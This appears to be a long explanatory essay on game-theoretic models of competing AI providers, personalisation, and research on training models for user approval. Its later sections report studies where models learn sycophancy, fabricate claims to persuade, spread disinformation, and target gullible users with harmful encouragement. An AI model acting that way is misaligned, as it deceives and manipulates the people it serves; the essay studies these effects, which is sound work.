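Many users don't consult every system before every decision. A hospital may try several and then sign a contract with one. Collina and colleagues model this as a separate game. The providers commit to their rules, and the user works out her average payoff from consulting each provider alone. She picks the best, breaking ties by a fixed order, and then consults only that one. The providers she turned down still gain or lose from what she does.

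Their Theorem 6 gives the same guarantee in this game, at least the benchmark minus 2*ε* in every equilibrium, without the identical induced distribution condition. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the user gets less than the benchmark minus 2*ε* in some equilibrium. Any provider that switched to the user-optimal rule would then offer her more than she gets now, so she would choose it and consult nobody else. The outcome would therefore be the same whichever provider switched. Because this is an equilibrium, no provider gains by switching, which gives one inequality per provider. Weighting and adding these inequalities, as in steps 3 to 5, shows that she gets at least the benchmark minus 2*ε*, which contradicts the assumption.

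The two drug companies show how rivalry produces this result. Suppose the doctor has chosen company B, whose model wrongly recommends drug B for half of the patients who need drug A. Her utility is 0.58, company B's is 0.70 and company A's is only 0.46. Company A can win her over with a model that wrongly recommends drug A for half of the patients who need drug B. Fewer patients need drug B, so her utility rises to 0.62, while company A's rises to 0.80 and company B's falls to 0.44. Company B can then respond with a model that makes fewer mistakes than its last one, much as two shops undercut each other's prices. Each company gains a little from mistakes in its own favour and loses much more from mistakes in its rival's favour. As long as any mistakes remain, the company they hurt can win the doctor back by offering slightly more accurate advice.

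This game drops the assumption about detailed messages, but its guarantee is weaker. With the yes-or-no systems, a doctor who can consult only one company never gets both answers. The theorem compares her with someone who has a single aligned provider under the same limits, and that person may have much less information than the systems have combined.

Collina and colleagues add that Theorem 6 can hold even if market alignment fails for some actions and states. It is enough that the weighted average overstates the user's utility by at most *ε* in the outcomes that equilibria produce, and understates it by at most *ε* in the outcomes that the user-optimal rule produces. The guarantee would still hold, for example, if the drug companies disagreed with the doctor about a treatment that nobody would ever prescribe.

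### The judge hears both lawyers

The judge got 5/3 when a defence attorney was her only source, the same as if she had convicted everyone without hearing their cases. Yachbes and Tardos (2026) found in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* that a lone AI system can be almost as unhelpful in a broader class of decisions. In their model, a user guesses the answers to *n* yes-or-no questions and scores a point for each correct guess. The system knows all the answers but aims to get her to guess "yes" as often as possible.

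Yachbes and Tardos prove that if the answers are independent, she gains nothing from the system. Whenever "yes" is the less likely answer to a question, the system does best to recommend "yes" every time it is true and just often enough when it is false to leave her indifferent, as the attorney's blunt test did. If the answers are correlated, a recommendation on one question can reveal something about another, so the system may not be able to control what she learns about each question separately. Even then, she recovers at most half of the points she would have missed on her own, and her score never rises by more than 50%. The largest increase they demonstrate is about 26% (a factor of 39/31), in a case with six questions. These results assume that when several policies are equally good for the system and none is better, it uses the one that is best for her.

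Collina and colleagues add a prosecutor to the courtroom who always prefers a conviction, and more strongly when the defendant is guilty. For every verdict and every defendant, the two lawyers' payoffs add up to the judge's. For example, when the judge convicts a guilty defendant, the prosecutor gets 2, the attorney gets 0 and the judge gets 2. Market alignment therefore holds with no error once the payoffs are rescaled so that the weights add up to 1.

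Now suppose that each lawyer ignores the other and acts as if he were the judge's only source. The judge convicts if she hears nothing, which is the prosecutor's best outcome, so he reveals nothing. The attorney commissions his blunt test. Only that test gives the judge any information, so she gets 5/3 again. She is no better off than if she had heard from neither lawyer, even though market alignment holds and she has two sources.

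This outcome is not an equilibrium once the lawyers take each other into account. The expected payoffs show why.

| | Judge | Prosecutor | Defence attorney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lawyer ignores the other | 5/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Either lawyer reveals everything | 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 |

When the attorney uses the blunt test, the judge convicts only half of the guilty, and the prosecutor gets 2/3. By revealing everything, the prosecutor would get all of the guilty convicted and double his payoff. The attorney would lose 1/3 but could not prevent it, because he cannot make the judge forget what the prosecutor has shown her.

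No other equilibrium can leave the judge with less than 2 either. The lawyers' payoffs always sum to hers, so if she got less than 2, they would also get less than 2 between them. Full disclosure would give the prosecutor 4/3 and the attorney 2/3, which sum to 2. At least one of them would therefore be getting less than his share under full disclosure, and he could get that share by revealing everything, so the outcome would not be an equilibrium. The argument works even though the lawyers' game isn't zero-sum, since their combined payoff rises from 5/3 to 2 when the judge learns the truth.

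Two defence attorneys with identical payoffs could leave the judge at 5/3 even in equilibrium. They do not satisfy market alignment, because no weighted average of their payoffs rewards convicting the guilty. A second source helped the judge only when it had different aims from the attorney and a reason to respond to what he did.

### What the proofs assume

Both theorems compare a provider's utility before and after it switches rules, so they depend on what that utility includes. In the model, a provider cares about what the user does even if she never consults its system. That makes sense for a drug company, which gains or loses a sale whoever advised the doctor. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant may care much more about being the one the user consults. Paying a fee to the chosen provider would not by itself invalidate Theorem 6, because it would give the other providers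 another reason to offer the user a better rule. But she has to award the fee to the provider that serves her best, which may not be the one she likes most.

The model also assumes that all the systems observe the same information. Otherwise the user-optimal rule might require facts that only one provider has, and its rivals would be unable to switch to that rule. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption by using a lower benchmark, a user whose aligned provider knows only what all the providers know. It also allows for many users with different aims. But if each drug company alone knows its drug's side effects, a guarantee based on shared information may leave out much of what the doctor needs.

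Providers must also keep to their rules. Suppose the prosecutor has promised to reveal everything and then learns that a defendant is innocent. He would still get 1 from a conviction and nothing from an acquittal, so he would like to break his promise. If he could, the judge would have no reason to trust him, and she would lose the disclosure that improved her result from 5/3. Without commitment, the game becomes one of cheap talk, in which even two well-informed experts may leave the decision-maker only partly informed.

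The model's strongest assumptions are about the user. She has to know every provider's rule, calculate how much each would be worth to her, draw the right conclusions from the answers she gets, and choose the best action. The first step of the proof depends on all of this. Company B gains 0.40 by revealing which drug each patient needs only because the doctor recognises that its advice has become reliable and prescribes accordingly. If she couldn't tell, company B would have no reason to change.

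Finally, the theorems describe providers who have reached an equilibrium, which may be hard to find. Yachbes and Tardos cite work by Hossain and colleagues on persuasion with several senders, where computing even one sender's best response is NP-hard and finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard. No known method does either quickly in every case. The proofs don't need a full equilibrium, though, only that no provider would gain by switching to the user-optimal rule. The user then gets the benchmark minus 2*ε*, even if providers have overlooked other strategies that would serve them better.

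## Many different users: personalised and uniform models

In the drug example, the doctor was the only user of the companies' models. A real provider serves many people who want different things, and it may gain when one of them is well informed and lose when another is. Researchers call serving people with different aims at once "pluralistic alignment", and most of them have studied how one developer could achieve it with one model. In their second paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (February 2026), Collina and colleagues ask whether competition between self-interested providers could achieve it instead. The answer depends heavily on whether a provider can treat its users differently.

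### The personalised game and the anonymous game

In the personalised game, each provider commits to a separate conversation rule for each user. A user sees only the rules offered to her, picks one provider, talks to its system and acts. A chatbot that remembers each account holder fits this game. In the anonymous game, each provider commits to one public rule for all users, as with an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

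Since the providers in this paper may know different things, each user's benchmark is what she would get from an aligned provider that knows only what every provider knows. If company A has data on a drug's effects on the heart and liver, and company B has data on its effects on the heart and kidneys, the aligned provider would have only the heart data.

Information can also overlap without being identical. Suppose the doctor needs a patient's blood pressure, which company A measures exactly and company B measures with random error. Company A could reproduce company B's kind of reading by adding the same sort of error to its own, so the noisy reading counts as shared. Collina and colleagues call such a signal a common garbling. Every provider can generate it from its own data, and its probability distribution given the true state is the same whichever provider generates it. A user's benchmark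 is the most she could expect from a rule based on a common garbling.

### Weak and strong market alignment

With many users, a provider's utility depends on what all of them do. Weak market alignment has two parts. The first is that each provider's utility splits into separate stakes in separate users. If *F*ⱼᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *y*) is provider *j*'s stake in what user *i* does, then its total utility must be within *εₚ* of

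*λ*ⱼ₁*F*ⱼ₁(*a*₁, *y*) + … + *λ*ⱼₙ*F*ⱼₙ(*a*ₙ, *y*) + a constant.

The weights *λ* measure how much the provider cares about each user, and none of them is negative. A company that sold record-keeping software and gained only if two hospitals chose the same system would not satisfy this part, because its gain from one hospital's choice would depend on the other's.

The second part applies the single-user condition to each user. Each user's utility must be within *εᵤ* of a constant plus a weighted sum of the providers' stakes in her, with non-negative weights *w*ⱼᵢ. Any provider with a positive weight must also care about her at least a little.

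Strong market alignment requires each provider's utility to be within *ε* of a constant plus a non-negative weighted sum of the users' utilities. Every user must have a positive weight in at least one provider's sum. A provider may weight some users far more than others, but apart from the *ε* error, it never gains from making anyone worse off.

The two drug companies in the earlier example satisfy the weak condition but not the strong one. Company A got 1.0 when the doctor rightly prescribed drug A and 0.4 when she rightly prescribed drug B, while she got 0.7 either way. Multiplying her utility by a number and adding a constant gives the same value in both cases, which must differ from 1.0 or 0.4 by at least 0.3, so *ε* is at least 0.3. Collina and colleagues prove that the strong condition always implies the weak one.

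Each condition needs to hold only for some group of providers, not every provider in the market. The benchmark then uses the information that group shares, which may be more than all the providers share.

### A separate contest for each user

Under weak market alignment, every user does nearly as well as her benchmark in every equilibrium of the personalised game (Theorem 3.1). User *i* gets at least her benchmark minus 2*εᵤ* minus 2*εₚμ*ᵢ, where *μ*ᵢ is the sum of *w*ⱼᵢ/*λ*ⱼᵢ over the providers that count towards her utility.

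Suppose some user gets less than this. Any provider in the group could offer her, and nobody else, the rule that serves her best. She would take it, since it beats what she has. Other users would still be offered the same rules, so they would act as before and the provider's stakes in them would not change. In an equilibrium no provider gains by making this offer, so its stake in her cannot rise by more than the error allows. Weighting and adding the providers' stakes in her, as in the single-user proof, shows that her utility would hardly rise either, which contradicts the assumption that she was doing badly.

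So when a user is badly served, a rival can gain by serving her better, without affecting its dealings with anyone else. If the providers' utilities split up exactly, so that *εₚ* is zero, a user who makes up a millionth of a company's concerns has the same guarantee as its biggest customer. This assumes that tailoring a rule is free. A company that had to spend money on each one would not tailor rules for its least important users.

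Small users lose protection quickly as *εₚ* rises above zero. Suppose two providers each have a *w* of 0.5 and a *λ* of 0.01 for some user. Then *μ* is 100, and an *εₚ* of only 0.001 lowers her guarantee by 0.2.

### How a uniform model can leave everyone uninformed

Theorem 4.1 shows that weak market alignment is not enough in the anonymous game. Collina and colleagues prove this with a market of two providers and two users, which can be illustrated with an outbreak.

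One of ten equally likely strains of a disease has reached both the north and the south of a country. A doctor in each region can prescribe either a drug that works against only one strain or a general remedy that helps a little against all ten. The right drug is worth 0.9 to the doctor, the general remedy 0.1 and a wrong drug nothing. Neither doctor can identify the strain, but two companies' AI models can. Guessing which drug to prescribe has an expected value of 0.9 ÷ 10 = 0.09, so without help each doctor prescribes the general remedy and gets 0.1.

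Company 1 gets 1/3 if the northern doctor prescribes the right drug and 2/3 if the southern doctor prescribes the general remedy. Company 2 gets 1/3 if the southern doctor prescribes the right drug and 2/3 if the northern doctor prescribes the general remedy. Weak market alignment holds exactly. For example, the northern doctor's utility is 0.9 times company 1's payoff from her prescription plus 0.1 times company 2's.

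In the anonymous game, whatever a model tells one doctor it also tells the other.

| | Each doctor | Each company |
|---|---|---|
| Both models stay silent | 0.1 | 2/3 |
| Either model names the strain | 0.9 | 1/3 |

A company that named the strain would gain 1/3 in one region and lose 2/3 in the other. Partial disclosure wouldn't help it either, because if its hints led the doctors to give up the general remedy with probability *p*, its payoff would be at most 2/3 − *p*/3. It is therefore an equilibrium for both companies to stay silent, and both doctors then get 0.1 when they could have had 0.9.

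The doctors in this example want exactly the same thing. They can still be left uninformed because each company wants one doctor informed and the other uninformed, and cares more about keeping the second uninformed. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium whenever at least two providers can reveal everything, but the theorem shows that the market can get stuck in the bad outcome, silence, which both companies prefer in this example.

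Personalisation removes it, because company 1 can now tell only the northern doctor the strain, and company 2 can tell only the southern doctor.

| | Company 1 | Company 2 | Northern doctor | Southern doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither company tells anyone | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only company 1 tells the northern doctor | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Only company 2 tells the southern doctor | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
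| Both do | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Company 1 gains 1/3 by telling the northern doctor, whatever company 2 does, and company 2 has the same reason to tell the southern one. Each doctor ends up with 0.9, and each company gets half what it would have had if neither had said anything.

The result requires that the doctors keep what they learn to themselves. If the northern doctor told her colleague in the south, company 1 would again lose more than it gained by informing the northern doctor, and silence would again be an equilibrium. In the model each user sees only her own conversation, but real users post answers online and discuss them with each other.

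The protection that personalisation can offer users also requires competition. A single owner of both companies would get 4/3 from telling the doctors nothing and 2/3 from informing both, so it would inform neither, with or without personalisation. Collina and colleagues point to earlier work on a single sender with several receivers, in which the sender can use private messages to exploit each receiver separately.

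### The parallel with personalised prices

A similar pattern occurs in pricing. Thisse and Vives (1988), in *On the Strategic Choice of Spatial Price Policy*, studied two firms in different places that can either charge everyone the same price or vary the price by customer. In the unique equilibrium, both firms vary their prices, although their profits may be higher with uniform prices.

Suppose two shops stand at either end of a mile-long road, customers live evenly along it, travel costs them £1 a mile, and the goods cost the shops nothing. If both shops charge everyone the same price, that price settles at £1, and each shop earns 50p per customer on the road. If both can quote personal prices, each offers discounts to people who live near the middle and could easily go to the other shop. Prices then range from £1 for customers next to a shop to almost nothing for those halfway along the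 road, and each shop's profit falls to 25p per customer. Yet neither shop would gain by going back to a uniform price alone, because it would earn only 12.5p, while its rival, still quoting personal prices, would earn about 56p.

The order of moves matters, as it did for persuasion. In Thisse and Vives's game, a firm that charges a uniform price sets it before a discriminating rival responds. A later paper, *On the strategic choice of spatial price policy*, has the discriminating firm move first. It finds that when customers are not willing to pay much, there are two equilibria, one in which both firms discriminate and one in which both charge uniform prices.

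As with Stackelberg's two firms, the parallel can reassure an AI user only so far, because advice is harder to compare than prices.

### What strong alignment restores and a newcomer can break

Strong market alignment restores a guarantee for uniform models. Theorem 4.3 applies when one rule is best for every user, as revealing everything is when messages are detailed enough. Each user then gets at least her benchmark minus 2*ε*/*λ*, where *λ* is the largest weight that any provider in the group gives her. A provider that benefits when users benefit has no reason to withhold a rule that is best for all of them. The proof relies little on competition, since one such provider would disclose everything even without competitors. Having several providers helps mainly because one may give weight to a user whom another neglects.

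Sometimes no single rule suits everybody, because the conversation is too short to tell each user all she might want to know. In Theorem 4.4, the provider personalises without knowing its users in advance, by asking each user who she is in the first round and following the rule that suits her best in the remaining rounds. She has no reason to lie, because any other answer leads to a rule designed for somebody else.

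This rule uses up one round of conversation, and the guarantee can shrink a great deal as the number of users grows. If the provider switches to it, each of the other users might lose up to the value of one round, and the provider weighs their combined loss against one user's gain. With 1,000 equally weighted users, that user's guarantee falls by 999 times the value of a round, in addition to the term for *ε*. To keep that reduction below 0.1, a round must be worth no more than about 0.0001 to anyone.

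New users also keep arriving, and their interests may not fit either condition. In the personalised game, existing users keep their guarantees regardless of what a newcomer wants or the providers' attitudes towards her, but she gets no guarantee herself (Theorem 5.1). The existing users are protected because each provider deals with her separately.

In the anonymous game, adding one user can leave the others worse off. The example behind Theorem 5.2 starts with one provider, one user and two equally likely states. The user gets 1 for matching her action to the state and 2/3 for opting out, and the provider gets half of her payoff, so it tells her the state and she gets 1. Then a second user with the same payoffs joins. The provider now gets 1/4 if the first user matches the state or 1/6 if she opts out, plus 1/2 if the second user opts out. Without information, both users opt out and the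 provider gets 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. If it tells both users the state, it gets only 1/4. It therefore withholds the state, and the first user's payoff falls from 1 to 2/3.

A second provider with the same interests might not help, because the two providers could both stay silent in equilibrium. If the second provider instead did not care what the newcomer did, it would disclose the state and restore the first user's payoff.

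### A test with survey answers

Collina and colleagues tested how closely real language models meet the two conditions. They used OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues' 2023 dataset of how American demographic groups and language models answer the same survey questions. The questions came from two rounds of a Pew Research Center panel, one in 2017 on gender and health and one in 2021 on the economy and democracy.

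Each demographic group stood in for a user, each language model for a provider, each question for a state and each answer for an action. A group's utility from an answer was the share of its members who gave that answer, and a model's utility was the probability it assigned to the answer. To test the weak condition, the researchers fitted the combination of models, with non-negative weights, that best reproduced each group's answers, then measured the error on held-out questions.

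The combinations fitted the groups substantially better than either the best single model or a plain average of the models. Each added model improved the fit by less than the one before. Among ideological groups, the "very conservative" group was consistently the hardest to fit. Among religious groups, Protestants were the hardest in the 2017 survey and agnostics in the 2021 survey. Among income groups in 2021, people earning $100,000 or more were the hardest. The hardest groups' errors were 5% to 20% above the average across all groups of the same type.

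For the strong condition, the researchers tried to reproduce each model's utility from the groups' utilities. The errors were roughly 40% higher than for the weak condition according to the paper's introduction, and 30–40% higher according to its detailed results, though the two fits have different targets. Coverage was a bigger difficulty, because a single model may give some groups very little weight. Theorem 4.3 multiplies the error by one divided by the weight that a group carries with its most favourable provider. With a single model, this factor for the worst-served political group was about 7 at best and more than 10,000 at worst. Adding one or two models cut it by orders of magnitude. Religious groups needed four or five models, and some small ones, such as Mormons and Jews, depended heavily on particular models.

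Even with a factor of 7, the guarantee falls by 14*ε*. Since utilities run from 0 to 1, it becomes vacuous once *ε* exceeds about 0.07.

These results are more favourable than those a test of the theorems would give. The theorems depend on the largest error over all answers and questions, whereas the experiment measured a typical error, which is never larger. Every model in the experiment also had a utility that splits exactly into separate stakes, so the test could not show whether real companies' interests split this way. Finally, a model's prediction of how people answer a survey differs from its developer's interest in what people do.

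### The risks of personalisation

In these theorems, personalisation means only that a provider can offer each user a different rule. The theorems still assume that each user knows which rules she is offered, correctly judges what each is worth, and has aims that nothing the provider says can change. These assumptions exclude much of what people fear from AI systems that know them well.

For example, a system that flattered a user by agreeing with her whatever the facts would do her no harm in the model. She would know that its agreement carried no information, and she would choose a rival that offered real advice. In practice, users may take agreement as evidence or enjoy it, and many systems appear to become more agreeable when they are given information about the user.

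For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 American students. They then had five language models give personal advice with and without this data as context. A memory profile of the user raised the rate of overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

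*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that controlled for whether agreement was deserved. It gave 14 models 3,298 messages containing claims that were false, disputed or impossible to verify, and counted the replies that wrongly went along with them. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of such replies by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the effect depended on the profile matching the user. The profiles were synthetic, so the figures measure how sensitive the models are to profiles, not how often this happens in real use. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that systems that extract memories from past conversations were more sycophantic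 than systems that reread the conversations. It proposed keeping the assistant's own turns in the record as one remedy.

The evidence that tailoring makes AI more manipulative is weaker. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and never by more than 1. Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.29 points. Other results are mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for donations beat generic ones in one study but not in another. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites both work in which GPT-4 out-argued human debaters when it had demographic details about its opponent and large studies that found little benefit from targeting.

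A uniform model can still be very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI outdid professional canvassers by 5.9 percentage points. These experiments suggest that forbidding personalisation would remove only a small part of the risk of political persuasion. However, they measured single conversations, and a system that has interacted with someone for years might have more information to use.

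Averages can also hide harm to a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a small language model trained on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. In one experiment, only 2% of the users were gullible enough to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged them in habits such as drug abuse, while giving everyone else sound advice. The users were simulated and the model is now old, but the finding points to a difficulty with the personalised game. In the anonymous game, a user can learn about a provider's rule from other people's experience, but when every user gets a different rule, she may learn nothing about her own from their good reviews.

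The model also takes her aims as given. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which argues for personalisation, warns that a system might gradually shift what its users want in ways that suit its owner. A provider that could do this would have another way to close the gap between its aims and hers, and her utility function would no longer fairly measure how well it had served her. The paper presents this warning as an argument, not a measured effect.

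The model doesn't include loss of privacy, since a user's utility depends only on her action and the state. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about its users, using data donated by 80 people. In 96% of cases, the user had not explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember anything. About 28% of the memories contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure. ChatGPT had stored health information about 35% of the participants, although OpenAI says it trains the system not to store sensitive details unasked. These shares are approximate, because another AI model labelled the memories and agreed with human annotators on the legal categories only 74% of the time.

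These profiles affect competition as well as privacy. In the personalised game, every provider can tailor its rule to a user from the start. In practice, only the company she already uses has her history. A rival whose aims suit her better may still give her worse advice at first, unless she can transfer her profile or is willing to give the rival the same information again.

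## The case that competition harms: winning approval instead of serving users

In Collina and colleagues' game, a doctor chooses one AI provider after a trial. A drug company wins her back by offering slightly more accurate advice, because she can judge every model's accuracy before she chooses. If she instead picked the model with the clearest, quickest and most agreeable answers, a company would gain nothing from accuracy she couldn't see and would spend its money on those qualities. Competition would then make the models more appealing and possibly less useful.

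The strongest version of this argument applies even to providers with good intentions. Users notice some qualities of an answer at once, such as fluency and confidence, but notice others late or never, such as an omitted side effect or a security flaw in code. A company can record which answers people prefer and train its systems to produce more of them. A company that refuses loses users to one that does, however much it cares about them. This pressure pushes every provider in the same direction, and market alignment gives no protection against a bias that all providers share.

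The answer that appeals to people can differ from the accurate one, even on questions of fact. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a language model. Those whose model argued for the theory rated the model as more informative than did those whose model argued against it.

### Visible and hidden quality

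Economists call this a multitask problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, argue that employers often pay fixed wages, even when they have good measures of output and their workers respond strongly to incentive pay, because most jobs involve several tasks, some of which are hard to measure. A teacher paid according to test scores, for example, will spend more time preparing pupils for tests and less on everything else. If the neglected tasks matter enough, the employer does better by weakening the incentive.

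Users are in a similar position to the employer because they reward providers with their business. But an employer can weaken incentives by paying a fixed wage, while no single user can weaken the incentives of a whole market. Each user picks the provider that looks best to her.

The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from Holmstrom and Milgrom. A provider divides its effort between visible quality *v* and hidden quality *h*, subject to *v*² + *h*² = 1. Users benefit equally from both, so the system's true value to them is *v* + *h*. But they choose a provider based on *v* + *θh*, where *θ* is the fraction of hidden quality they can detect.

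Near the limit, adding a small unit of hidden quality lowers visible quality by *h*/*v* units and raises the system's appeal by *θ*. The provider therefore adds hidden quality until *h*/*v* equals *θ*. The table shows the rounded results.

| Fraction of hidden quality users detect (*θ*) | Visible quality | Hidden quality | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
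| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.09 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Users who detect half of the hidden quality lose only 5% of the true value they could have had. Those who detect a tenth of it (*θ* = 0.1) lose 23%, and hidden quality falls from 0.71 to 0.10. A provider can't easily resist this change, because keeping an even split would make it less appealing to these users than a rival that had followed their choices. Its appeal would be 0.78 against the rival's 1.00, even though its true value would be higher, at 1.41 against 1.09.

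The losses are greater if the visible part has no value of its own, as with flattery. True value then equals *h*, which drops to 0.10 when it could have been 1.

Users might still be worse off with a monopolist, because a company with no rivals might supply less of both qualities than it could. If it worked at half the limit and split its effort evenly, it would supply 0.35 of each, for a true value of 0.71. That is well below the 1.09 under competition when *θ* is 0.1, although the monopolist would supply more of the hidden quality. With an even split, the monopolist would beat competition only if it worked at more than 77% of the limit. It might do so if it cared about its users or feared a regulator. But a monopolist that still had to persuade people to use AI at all would favour visible quality for the same reason competing companies do.

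### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training language models to win over an audience makes them less honest. The title refers to "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition that leads everyone to sacrifice something they value.

The experiment has three tasks. In the sales task, a model writes a pitch for an electronics product based on its Amazon description. In the election task, it turns a real candidate's biography into a short campaign speech, and in the social media task, it turns a news article into a post designed to attract likes. The model is instructed to stay faithful to its source. Each task has 1,024 training items and 1,024 test items.

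The audience is 20 characters, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each character reads two messages, comments on them and chooses one. El and Zou used these reactions to train two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages about the same item and trains on the one most of the audience chose. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict the audience's comments.

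After training, each model competed against its original version. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for misrepresentation in sales pitches, populist language in speeches, encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts, and disinformation in both speeches and posts.

The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour.

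The gains in sales, votes and engagement are percentage points above an even split, so 6.3% more sales means the trained model won 56.3% of its contests with the untrained one. The increases in bad behaviour are relative to initial rates that were mostly low. The next table gives those rates and the win rate of the same trained model.

| Measure | Model and training | Win rate | Rate before | Rate after | Relative change |
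|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Populism in elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 26.69% | 30.01% | +12.5% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Harmful encouragement on social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16.3% |

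The 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing is therefore three or four extra pitches in 1,024, and the 188.6% increase in disinformation is about 32 extra posts. The table also shows that the abstract's sales and election figures combine different models or training methods. The 6.3% gain in sales is for Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning, whose misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. The 4.9% gain in votes is for Llama trained with text feedback, whose disinformation rose by 26.2% and populism by 8.5%.

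Bad behaviour increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The exception was Llama on social media. Its disinformation fell from 7.78% of posts to 6.64% after rejection fine-tuning and to 5.53% after text feedback, and it still won more often than before.

Qwen's sales results also fit the theory poorly. Its misrepresentation rose by 57% after rejection fine-tuning, yet it won only 50.1% of its contests. If deception didn't win customers, it is hard to argue that success required it. Some of the increase may come from the training itself, or from noise in a measure that flags only about ten pitches in a thousand. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen messages would help separate these explanations, but El and Zou don't report one.

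### What the simulated audience can show

The word "disinformation" suggests something worse than what the experiment measured. GPT-4o checked whether a message contained any number or quantitative claim missing from the source. In one of El and Zou's examples, an article about a bombing reports at least 78 deaths and the trained model's post says 80. In another, a sales pitch describes a watch case as silicone when the product description doesn't mention the material. Both are real errors, and the second could matter to a customer with a silicone allergy. El and Zou checked GPT-4o's labels by hand on 100 messages and found them mostly accurate, but GPT-4o missed four of the ten messages that encouraged harmful behaviour.

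The audience is a more serious limitation, since El and Zou's sample characters are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, training still raised win rates. On average, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18.0% and populism by 19.3%, but disinformation in elections did not change and harmful encouragement fell by 5.7%. On social media, disinformation fell in three of the four combinations of model and training method. It rose only for Qwen with text feedback, by 77.4%, compared with the 188.6% that the abstract reports for the same combination.

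El and Zou also showed 49 pairs of product descriptions to 38 human participants, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). This is close to the 55.9% win rate in the simulation, which suggests that the gain in appeal was real, at least for sales. El and Zou did not test whether people preferred the pitches that contained false claims.

The simulated audience could not inspect a product, return it or warn other customers. In the terms of the earlier illustration, *θ* was close to zero for any error in the messages. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications, which might reduce the effect.

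It is also debatable how much of this is due to competition. During training, a model's message competes only with another message the same model wrote. A monopolist that trained its model on customers' reactions would use the same procedure and might get the same result. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on thumbs-up ratings learned to manipulate gullible users without any competitor involved. *Moloch's Bargain* is therefore better evidence about training for approval than about competition. Competition matters if it makes providers rely more on such training, and whether it does depends partly on how they make money.

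### Later experiments on persuasion and profit

Work from 2026 supports the link between training for approval and dishonesty, though in different settings. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to play the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Each model received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to convince another AI model, playing a juror, that the defendant was guilty. Its reward depended almost entirely on how much it changed the juror's belief.

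Training Qwen3-4B increased the average shift in a juror's belief from 49 to 86 percentage points when the juror initially put the chance of conviction at 10%. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more in two tasks they had not practised, selling a house viewing and giving nutrition advice. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest methods.

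Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate, since the models became worse during training at recognising when the evidence did not support their own claims. But after Wei and colleagues taught the models to spot fabrications almost perfectly, the models still used about as many dishonest methods as before. Telling the models which methods to avoid helped at first, but the effect faded during training.

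A direct penalty worked better. When each dishonest method reduced the reward, the models used 55–57% fewer of them, but their persuasiveness improved by only 26–27%. Adding honest demonstrations from a stronger model made the models both more honest and more persuasive. Honesty still meant giving up some persuasiveness, which a company with no rivals could do more easily than one that might lose customers to a more persuasive competitor. The experiment did not include a competitor, so it can't show how many customers a company would lose this way.

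*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that, in simulated conversations, models consistently became less honest when trained on answers that biased users preferred.

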